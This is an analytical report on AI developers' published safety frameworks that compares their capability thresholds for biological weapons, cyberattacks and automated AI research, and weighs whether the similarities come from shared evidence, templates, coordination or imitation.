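# Why AI developers' safety thresholds resemble each other: shared evidence, coordination or imitation

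## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. The developer names the abilities it considers dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and commits to stronger precautions, or to a halt, once a model has them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, and models with advanced autonomy, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

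Safety frameworks set capability thresholds for dangerous abilities. Each threshold describes a level of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Many thresholds are similar across developers. The clearest example is the threshold for biological weapons, which a model reaches when it significantly helps people with little training to make one. Developers may have arrived at similar thresholds by reasoning independently, reading the same evidence, agreeing on them together, or copying each other.

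### How one threshold works

Safety frameworks follow an if-then logic. If a model can do a certain thing, the developer must have a certain safeguard in place before going further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lets a reader follow one threshold from beginning to end.

OpenAI starts from a threat scenario in which a model lowers the barriers to making or using a weapon, so that people who now lack the knowledge could do it. It counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. A Tier 1 model gives little more help than a search engine, or minor help to experts. A Tier 2 model gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that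 enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

Tier 2 is a threshold for non-expert uplift, the extra ability a non-expert gains from a model compared with what they could do without it. The measurement therefore depends on what other tools the person has. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It presumably chose that year so that a new model wouldn't look harmless merely because last year's model already gave the same help.

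Developers cannot test a model by giving it to novices and waiting to see whether they produce a weapon, so OpenAI measures proxies. It decides in advance which evaluation scores would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, then runs the evaluations before release. A low score can help rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. To establish that, OpenAI uses slower and more expensive evidence, such as red-teaming (experts deliberately trying to get dangerous help from the model), consultations with specialists, and evaluations by outside organisations.

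The developer then makes a determination, which is its decision that a given model has, has not, or may have reached the threshold. OpenAI describes this as a judgement based on all the evidence rather than any single score. It errs toward caution by treating the ability it elicited as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later get more out of the same model. It has also sometimes treated a model as having reached the threshold simply because it could not rule that out. The decision stays inside the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can override them. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of nine developers from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, recommends removing that power.

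The last step is to apply safeguards. If the remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI will accept, it does not release the model until further measures reduce the risk. If a model's capabilities reach the most dangerous level in its Preparedness Framework, called Critical, OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it plans to release the model.

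### From METR's proposal to the Paris deadline

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's original promise was a plain if-then commitment to pause the scaling of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level of danger.

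OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. It limited development and deployment based on risk level and set up the Safety Advisory Group, according to the summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. OpenAI could deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after applying safeguards. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024, days before governments and companies met in Seoul for the second international AI safety summit.

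On 21 May, the opening day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The UK government emphasised that the signatories included companies from the United States, China and the Middle East, but Zhipu AI was the only Chinese developer to sign. The drafters had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions against interpreting their absence as a lack of interest.

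The Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, the American start-up Magic and the chipmaker NVIDIA joined later, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an extension of the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, reported at the time that signatories were supposed to have their frameworks ready by the Paris summit.

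The deadline brought a rush of frameworks in February 2025 from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Canadian developer Cohere and G42 of Abu Dhabi, along with a draft from Elon Musk's xAI. Magic and the South Korean company Naver had already published theirs in the summer of 2024. This order of events narrows the possible explanations for the similarities a little. Three developers had frameworks before the Seoul commitments existed, so the commitments cannot explain what those three have in common. The shared deadline accounts well enough for when the later developers published, but not for where they set their thresholds.

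By then the developers also had an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, through which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other leading developers discuss and publish common safety practice. The UK AI Security Institute was also testing their models for the British government. In December 2025 its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together its research on more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

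All of these frameworks are subject to revision. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4 in 2026, five of them from 2026. Any comparison between two developers therefore depends on which versions are used and their dates.

### How many frameworks there are

About twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, but fewer have published a safety framework. METR counted twelve that had in December 2025, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also grades the frameworks of twelve developers. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it counted.

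| Position in December 2025 | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework with capability thresholds (9) | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
| Framework without capability thresholds (3) | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| A document of another kind (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

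Whether IBM and Samsung count toward the total depends on how a safety framework is defined. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), published on the same Friday in February, presents the company's existing governance as its response to the Seoul commitments. It describes IBM's ethics principles, its data management and a guide to responsible use of its Granite models, but names no level of dangerous capability at which IBM would change course. Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* keeps both separate from the twelve, which seems right because there is nothing to compare without a severe risk and a response to it.

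Since then, the law has begun to require safety frameworks that developers used to publish voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), this applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings, a think tank, estimates that roughly five to eight companies meet these criteria. The five it names (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) all had frameworks already.

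In the European Union, companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's safety chapter applies to models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, currently those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Mistral and IBM have signed the Code, while Meta has declined, according to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Signatories can keep their full frameworks private, so Mistral or IBM could have one that outsiders have never seen. OpenAI, for example, presents its public document as a summary of the framework it maintains for the Code.

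The two regimes have visibly led developers that already had a safety framework to publish a second framework document. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework because SB 53 requires one, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. OpenAI (2026) did much the same on 28 May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The number of documents has therefore risen even though the number of developers publishing them has barely changed, if at all.

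The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found current safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but no public framework at Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). It also found none at DeepSeek or Alibaba, which did not sign the Seoul commitments. The three Chinese companies have instead signed safety commitments drawn up in China. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, another Chinese text, is closer to a framework in the Seoul sense. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which builds its own models, and the consultancy Concordia AI released version 2.0 in July 2026. The World Internet Conference cites it among academic contributions rather than company policies, and it seems best read as guidance for other developers.

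The best figure for the end of 2026 is therefore still twelve of the twenty signatories, or thirteen developers in all counting the Shanghai laboratory. The count is least certain for the smaller signatories. The Future of Life Institute did not examine 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute, so the evidence that those four lack a framework dates from December 2025.

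### Why the cause of the similarity matters

A regulator has few direct ways to check whether a developer set its biological threshold in the right place, because nobody can test such a threshold to failure, as an engineer can test a beam. The easiest check is to compare it with other developers' thresholds. If they are all similar, that looks reassuring.

Lawmakers already rely on broader industry agreement. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and real cases, reproduces a passage of SB 53 in which California's legislature found that the major developers had made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". The legislature required such frameworks because not every developer was reporting consistently enough. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of frontier AI bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that across the American states the most demanding bills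 failed and more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

The Californian finding concerns the practice of having a framework, not any particular threshold. But the legislature let developers set their own thresholds, which they must describe. Signatories of the EU Code likewise define their own risk tiers. Officials in both places who want to assess a developer's threshold will therefore be tempted to judge it against those of other developers.

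Whether that is sensible depends on how the agreement came about. If nine developers each independently studied what novices can and cannot do with a model's help, and all arrived at the same threshold, that would be a good reason to think the threshold roughly right. If one developer set it and the other eight copied it, their agreement adds very little to the first developer's judgement. The first developer may still have chosen well, and a small company with no biologists on its staff may do better by copying a threshold than by guessing. But any mistake in a copied threshold is shared by everyone who uses it. If the threshold is too high, models from every developer could become dangerous before any framework required stronger safeguards, and a regulator would have no different threshold to compare it with.

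## How similar the thresholds are, and at what level of detail

Two safety frameworks can be alike in outline and quite different in detail. At the broadest level, they may have the same parts, such as thresholds, a testing schedule and a promise to stop. At a closer level, they may cover the same risk domains. Within a domain, developers may share the idea behind a threshold, for instance that a model becomes dangerous once it helps novices make a weapon, but word it differently and measure the help against different baselines. Even developers with identical wording could use different tests to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

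Safety thresholds can be compared at five levels: parts, domains, idea, wording (including the baseline) and tests. For biological weapons, nearly all developers with thresholds share the idea, but they share less of the wording and very little of the testing. For cyberattacks and automated AI research, their thresholds already differ in the idea.

### Parts and domains

METR compared the same twelve frameworks in March and December 2025, checking each for nine parts. The table shows how many frameworks contained each part.

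| Part of the framework | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Process for updating the framework | 12 | 12 |
| Accountability (internal or external oversight) | 10 | 12 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 |
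| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |

All the increases came from xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere, which had been among the developers missing the most parts. xAI had since replaced its draft with a finished framework.

These counts probably overstate the similarity. METR drew up its list in 2024 from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then looked for the same parts in the nine later documents, so the list would miss any part that only the later developers had thought of. The counts also record only whether a part is present. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers differ in how often they evaluate models, how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold, and how far their promises go. Some would delete a dangerous model's weights (the parameters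 that make it work), while others would only pause development.

The risk domains are also much alike, at least for weapons. Eleven of the twelve developers mention biological or chemical weapons. Cohere is the exception. Its framework centres on risks to its business users and covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. NVIDIA and Naver differ partly from the rest. NVIDIA lists persuasion and unlawful discrimination at scale as well as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and it scores each model from 1 to 5, with more internal review for higher scores. Naver names only two broad risks, loss of control and misuse, and gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse. Cohere, NVIDIA and Naver are also the three developers whose frameworks lack capability thresholds.

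Cyberattacks are nearly as common in METR's table of risks, but only six of the twelve companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) treat automated AI research as a danger in its own right or as part of a wider category of autonomy. Meta considers it only as something that could strengthen a model's other abilities.

The lists have not simply grown closer over time. In METR's March table, OpenAI covered persuasion and Google DeepMind did not. By December, OpenAI had dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind had added a similar category, harmful manipulation. OpenAI had also narrowed its weapons category to biology and chemistry, leaving nuclear and radiological threats as a subject for research.

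Counting domains also involves some judgement. METR lists two domains for G42, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, while Bengio and colleagues add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation.

### The shared idea in biology

The strongest case for similarity comes from *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. After discussions among its members and outside experts, the Forum described an emerging consensus on the non-expert uplift threshold and regarded its members' versions as slight variations on it. The Forum's own wording covers help with obtaining or using a biological weapon, as well as making one.

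The table below breaks down the six members' thresholds as the Forum recorded them in May 2025. It leaves out the separate thresholds that some members set for helping experts.

| Developer | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with what | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person who is not a subject-matter expert | "material uplift" | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
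| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | "significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 | Obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor | "significantly assist", giving a "substantial increase" in ability | Not stated | Cause a mass-casualty event |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill | "sufficient" capabilities | Other public resources currently available | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work |
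| Microsoft | A medium-skilled actor (High level) or a low-skilled one (Critical level) | "meaningful uplift" (High) or "significantly lowers the barriers" (Critical) | Not stated | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat |

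The thresholds are clearly similar in that each developer imagines someone who could not make the weapon alone and sets the threshold at the point where the model gives that person enough help to make it. Google DeepMind's threshold fits this pattern least well, because a low-resourced actor could be a trained biologist without much money.

Two developers outside the Forum's table, Magic and G42, also use the idea. Magic's threshold covers a non-expert who can synthesise a viable pandemic agent with the model's help, and G42's covers a person with only introductory biology experience. Including these two, eight of the nine developers with capability thresholds use the idea.

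The ninth developer, xAI, requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures how reliably the model refuses, so a very capable model could pass as long as its refusals held. The other eight developers first assess what the model could do for a malicious user before considering safeguards.

Developers also agree less on thresholds for helping experts. The Forum found full consensus only on low-skilled actors. Anthropic's higher threshold in 2025 concerned help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, while helping a single expert could be enough to meet OpenAI's. The Forum's table lists no such threshold for Amazon or Google DeepMind.

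### Baselines and the meaning of "significant"

The differences in the table's middle columns can change whether a developer decides that a model has reached a threshold. Suppose a new model gives novices exactly as much help as free models already on the internet. Amazon compares its models with other public tools, so it would measure no uplift. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021, so it would count all the help the model gives beyond what a 2021 search engine gave. OpenAI could therefore find that the model had reached its threshold while Amazon found that it had not, and both would have applied their own definitions correctly. Anthropic's 2023 baseline could lead to either result, depending on whether "online resources" included the early chatbots that were already public that year.

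A fixed-year baseline keeps the standard from drifting as public tools improve, but it becomes less realistic over time because attackers have newer tools. The Forum left open which of these baselines is right.

Later revisions have not settled which baseline to use. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind adopted a world without generative AI as its baseline, which is closer to OpenAI's approach than to Amazon's. Anthropic's wording also changed. METR's March comparison quotes Anthropic's threshold with a 2023 baseline and an attacker who has funding and up to a year to spend. The shorter statement that METR quotes in December, from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, has no baseline year or time limit.

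The thresholds are vaguer still about the amount of help. All the developers require the uplift to be "significant", "meaningful", "material" or something similar, but none of the thresholds gives a number. The Forum acknowledged that this leaves each developer to use its own judgement and makes the developers harder to compare. The vagueness is serious because the adjective decides where the threshold lies. If a model doubled a novice's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million, reasonable people could disagree about whether that was significant.

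Small differences in wording also change what a threshold covers. In the wording the Forum recorded, Anthropic's threshold covered help to obtain, produce *or* deploy a weapon, while Amazon's covers help to produce *and* deploy one. Read literally, Anthropic's threshold would have included a model that could help someone produce a weapon but not deploy it, while Amazon's would not. Amazon also requires that the person succeed "reliably", a condition OpenAI does not impose.

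### Tests for reaching the biological threshold

Developers have even less in common in how they test models. The Forum recommends using several kinds of evidence and suggests looking at the main obstacles a weapon-maker would face: planning, acquiring materials, designing and formulating the weapon, and releasing it. It also suggests testing whether a model can do biological research by itself. But it accepts that nobody yet knows which combination of results would show that a model had reached the threshold.

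Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, looked for a biological test that all developers could use. They wanted one that current models had not already mastered, that outsiders had validated, and that covered the whole path from planning an attack to carrying it out. None of the seven candidates they assessed met all three conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Virology Capabilities Test, but it tests practical laboratory knowledge, which is only one stage of the path. Four of the other candidates had each been used by only one developer.

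Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering the whole path. They compare people's scores with and without a model's help, and Anthropic decided in advance to treat a doubling as a warning sign. Scores were 1.82 times the unaided level with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Claude Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples were small and the results lacked confidence intervals. The trials also involved experts, so they do not show how much help would be significant for a novice.

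The procedures around the tests differ too. OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below the real threshold so that a model does not cross it unnoticed between assessments. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the real one, the company may move the alert. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy (April 2026) specified no test results in advance. According to Anterola and colleagues, the policy required a compelling argument that the model did not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe, and left the details to the report on each model.

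Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower biological threshold, and that many models already provided significant help on a literal reading of its upper one. In May 2026 it revised the upper threshold to more closely match the threat it had in mind (Anthropic, 2026). If a developer struggles to apply its own wording, similar wording at another company is weak evidence that the two would reach the same conclusion about a model.

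### Consensus or fragmentation

Anterola and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to the Forum's. In their view, developers have set thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, leaving a fragmented collection that outsiders can't compare or check. They worry that if nobody can tell whose threshold is stricter, a developer can weaken its own while still claiming to meet the same commitments as its rivals, which would put pressure on those rivals to follow.

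The Forum is an industry body with an interest in presenting its members as agreeing, and it chose to tabulate the thresholds where agreement was greatest. Anterola and colleagues have a reason to emphasise differences, because they are proposing a common minimum standard, which would be less necessary if one already existed. They compare only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they use Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which they describe as having a single CBRN level. By the time they published, the company had added a lower "Tracked Capability Level" for CBRN risks, intended to identify significant dangers before a model reaches the main threshold.

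The two accounts are compatible, however, on the facts of the biological threshold. Anterola and colleagues accept that the three companies' lower thresholds converge on the same general meaning, but they call this convergence "only textual" because the companies share no measurement for it. The Forum lists the baseline, the meaning of "significant" and the evidence needed among its open questions. The Forum is therefore right that the thresholds express a common idea, though Anterola and colleagues are right that they lack common baselines and tests.

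An explanation therefore has to account for why eight companies singled out help to non-experts with biological weapons as a point where ordinary precautions stop being enough. They could have started instead with help to trained biologists, who have fewer obstacles left to overcome, or set a limit on the probability of an attack. The explanation also has to account for the differences between the companies' thresholds, including their different baselines.

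### Cyberattacks and automated AI research

Developers' thresholds for cyberattacks have no comparable idea in common. Amazon and Microsoft base theirs largely on who gets the help, much as they do in biology. Amazon's, for instance, concerns a model that enables someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. OpenAI's High threshold concerns what the model does, such as automating a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help would lead to severe additional harm.

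Other cyber thresholds are more specific. Meta describes the automated compromise of a corporate network with up-to-date defences, and also includes large-scale fraud. Magic quantifies its threshold, in one version as a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding an unknown software flaw or breaking critical infrastructure. xAI had no cyber threshold in the framework that METR compared and relied on its models' refusals. Anthropic had listed cyber operations as a subject for investigation but dropped the category in February 2026 without setting a threshold.

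Two models released in April 2026 show how such differences can matter in practice. Anterola and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, which required safeguards under its framework. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Anthropic had not committed itself to any particular response at that level of ability, though it could still choose to take precautions.

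Developers' thresholds agree even less at the highest level. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks given only a high-level goal. Microsoft has a roughly comparable level, but Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. This difference took on practical importance in August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had no matching threshold for judging a model of similar ability.

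Developers share a worry that automated AI research could speed up AI development faster than people can keep it safe, but they define their thresholds differently. Anthropic's 2025 policy had one threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher and another for dramatically accelerating progress. OpenAI's High threshold is equivalent to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind has considered whether AI could automate whole research teams at similar cost, and Amazon has considered whether it could replace human researchers altogether.

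These thresholds may be easier to convert into a common measure than the biological ones, because several of them refer to a rate of progress. By 2026 Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the usual rate, provided that automation could plausibly account for much of it. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for "several months". Anterola and colleagues show that the two can be equivalent. Let *r* be the progress normally made in a year. Doubling the rate for a year adds *r* to the usual progress. Progress at five times the usual rate for *m* months adds 4*r* × *m*/12, or *rm*/3. These additions are equal when *m* is 3.

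The match depends on reading "several months" as three. If OpenAI meant six, its threshold would require twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's. The calculation also assumes that both companies use the same normal rate of progress, although OpenAI's baseline is 2024 alone and Anthropic's earlier wording referred to 2018–2024. Google DeepMind's threshold, progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", could fit almost any figure.

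Anterola and colleagues tried the measure on Mythos Preview, using a composite index of benchmark scores. They estimated that over the preceding four and a half months, Anthropic's models had improved 2.66 times as fast as their earlier trend. That is well below OpenAI's fivefold rate but above Anthropic's doubling. It still would not by itself meet Anthropic's threshold, because the period was shorter than a year and the index cannot measure how much of the acceleration came from automation.

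## Five explanations of similarity and what each predicts

Eight developers share the idea of a non-expert uplift threshold but differ over its details. Five things could explain the similarity: separate responses to the same problem, shared evidence and expert advice, a common template or requirement, coordination, and imitation. Everyday language doesn't clearly distinguish between them, so a company that "follows best practice" might be reading the research, filling in a template, keeping to an agreement or copying a rival.

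### What each explanation means

The explanations come apart if one asks what would have had to be different for a developer to choose a different threshold.

If developers responded separately to the same danger, a developer's threshold would have been different only if the danger, or the developer's own reasoning about it, had been different. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024) quotes the sociologist Max Weber's example of a street full of people who open their umbrellas when a shower starts. They are reacting to the rain and not to each other. AI developers may likewise have reacted to the same facts. For example, people without training far outnumber trained biologists, so a model that helps the untrained adds a great many possible attackers. A company could work that out without having read anyone else's framework.

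Developers share evidence when they reason from the same study, test result or expert's advice. If that evidence had been different, all of their thresholds might have changed, but a change in one developer's threshold would not have changed the others. Each developer still has to work out for itself what threshold the evidence supports.

A template is a text that a government, industry body or research group writes for developers to follow or fill in. If a template explains a developer's threshold, the developer would have written something else had the template been different, even with the same evidence. A template becomes a requirement when somebody can penalise a developer for ignoring it. How much similarity a template can explain depends on how much of the threshold it supplies. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice leave the thresholds to developers, so they could explain why a framework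 has thresholds but not why two companies set them at the same level.

Coordination means that developers decide on a practice together, each knowing that the others are taking part. Each developer's choice depends on the others', so any of them might have chosen differently if another had refused. Coordination doesn't require a signed agreement or a bad motive, but it does require more than contact, since two safety teams can compare notes without deciding anything together.

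Imitation means that a developer adopts a threshold because another developer has it, without checking the reasons for itself. The dependence runs one way. The imitator would have chosen differently if the first developer had, but the first developer need not know that the imitator exists. The imitator may want to save work, look respectable or keep up with a competitor.

More than one explanation can apply to the same template, depending on how each company came to use it. A template may propose a threshold and describe the experiments behind it. A developer that adopts the threshold because it is convinced by the experiments is responding to evidence, while one that just copies the threshold is following a template. Similarly, if the members of an industry body negotiate a definition and publish the result as a template, they have coordinated, but an outsider that adopts the text later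 has not.

A published threshold is also some evidence, because it shows a newcomer what a company with more biologists considered sensible. It isn't foolish to rely on that, but a newcomer that relies on it alone is imitating, since it hasn't looked at why the other company chose that threshold.

### How organisations and states come to resemble each other

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that once organisations form a recognisable field, their rational attempts to change make them more alike. They described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, such as governments. Mimetic pressure leads an organisation that is unsure what to do to imitate one that seems to be succeeding. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same standards and take them from one employer to the next.

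DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations are more likely to copy each other when their goals are ambiguous and their technology is uncertain. Both conditions fit AI safety fairly well, since developers still have no agreed test for the biological threshold. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect imitation among AI developers and to look for it, but it is not evidence that imitation happened.

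Political scientists have divided up similar ground for governments. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, asked why so many countries privatised state companies, opened their markets and became democracies in the late twentieth century. They set out four routes by which one country's policy can affect another's:

- Coercion: a powerful state or lender imposes the policy, for example as a condition of a loan.
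- Competition: a government matches its rivals so as not to lose investment or exports.
- Learning: a government changes its beliefs after seeing what the policy did elsewhere.
- Emulation: a government adopts what has come to seem appropriate, whatever the policy's actual effects.

They compare all four with a null hypothesis of independent choice. Anyone who claims that policies spread has to show that domestic conditions alone don't predict when each country acted. The same default seems fair for AI developers. Independent choice is easier to believe of Anthropic, though, which had no other developer's framework to read in September 2023, than of a company that published in February 2025, when there were several.

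Coercion corresponds roughly to a requirement, learning to shared evidence, and emulation to imitation. Competition is not one of the five explanations because it is a motive. A developer that loosens a threshold only because a rival has done so, without reconsidering the danger, is imitating the rival, whatever its motive.

The four routes leave out coordination by design. *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion* (Elkins and Simmons, 2005) reserves the word "diffusion" for uncoordinated interdependence, so a list of explanations taken only from the diffusion literature would leave out the possibility that developers settled their thresholds together. The typology in Holzinger and Knill's *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (2005) comes closer to what is needed here. It includes both harmonisation and independent problem-solving, alongside imposition, regulatory competition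 and transnational communication.

Expert advice is hard to place in any of these schemes. It can be a form of learning, when an expert supplies a finding that the listener can weigh. But *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) describes a school of thought that traces policy norms to communities of experts, who help define which goals are proper. If biosecurity specialists persuaded developers that help to novices was the risk to worry about, we would need to investigate whether the developers had weighed an argument or absorbed a convention.

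Researchers also disagree about how much governments learn from one another. In the conclusion to a book on the spread of liberal policies, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation, but thought that rational learning as economics textbooks describe it requires more information than governments can handle. Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion* (2012) is more favourable to learning. It cites work by Covadonga Meseguer, who calculated what a careful statistician would have concluded from other countries' growth figures and found that governments' market reforms tended to follow those conclusions, though not consistently for every policy.

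AI developers are less able than governments to learn this way. A finance ministry can check whether growth rose after a reform, but no one can count the biological attacks that a threshold prevented. Developers can learn from each other what models can do, which is relevant to where a threshold should go, but they have almost no way to learn which thresholds work.

### Galton's problem

In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton raised an objection to a conference paper that compared laws of marriage and descent among different peoples. According to Gilardi, he said that some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". Cases that influenced each other are not separate data points, which social scientists have called Galton's problem ever since.

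If five of the eight developers with a non-expert threshold had copied it from a sixth, the agreement would reflect at most three separate judgements. Copying also undermines statistical explanations of the agreement. If someone found that developers with biologists on their staff set stricter thresholds, but most of them had copied one company, the finding would rest largely on that company.

A comparison of government AI registers, which are public lists of the AI systems that government bodies use, shows how hard it is to infer a cause from similarity. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, reduced each register's design to 23 possible fields, such as the system's name, its legal basis and whether a person can appeal. They scored the similarity of each pair by dividing the number of fields that both registers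 have by the number that at least one has. Across 120 pairs, the scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.85, with an average of 0.53.

All the registers gave the system's name and the organisation responsible for it, and most gave a description, but only the American one had a field for appeals. The shared fields could come from borrowing, or equally from necessity, since a list of systems is useless without their names. Das and Guha looked for borrowing by checking whether registers that appeared close together in time were more alike. Pairs from within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for the rest. When the researchers reassigned the dates at random, a gap that large appeared about 18% of the time, so it could easily be chance.

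This does not show that governments designed their registers independently. The sample was small, and a test based on which fields exist would miss a government that had copied another's definitions word for word. Das and Guha conclude only that similarity alone "cannot establish borrowing". They argue that identifying a mechanism requires evidence about relationships between the adopters, such as a template that one took from another, technical assistance, shared professional networks, or records of how officials made their design decisions.

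METR's checklist of framework parts has the same limitation. All twelve frameworks include a process for updating them, but this is little help in explaining why the frameworks are similar, because developers working independently would probably include one too.

### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what one would expect to find if each explanation were the whole story.

| Evidence | Separate responses | Shared evidence or advice | Template or requirement | Coordination | Imitation |
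|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of dates | Any order, perhaps bunched after an event that alarmed everyone | After the study or advice became available | After the template, often near a deadline | Close together, after a period of discussion | Always later than the developer imitated |
| Odd wording in common | None beyond ordinary technical terms | Terms and figures from the source | The template's phrases | Phrases from the agreed text | The earlier developer's phrases, sometimes with its mistakes |
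| Citations | The developer's own tests and reasoning | The same studies or advisers | The template or law | An industry body or joint statement | The earlier framework, or nothing |
| Contact between developers | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, though each needs access to the source | Unnecessary | Necessary, directly or through a go-between | Unnecessary, because the imitator can read the published text |
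| Where the texts still differ | Wherever the problem allows more than one sensible answer | Where the evidence runs out | In the blanks that the template leaves | On points the parties left open | In details that the imitator had to adapt |
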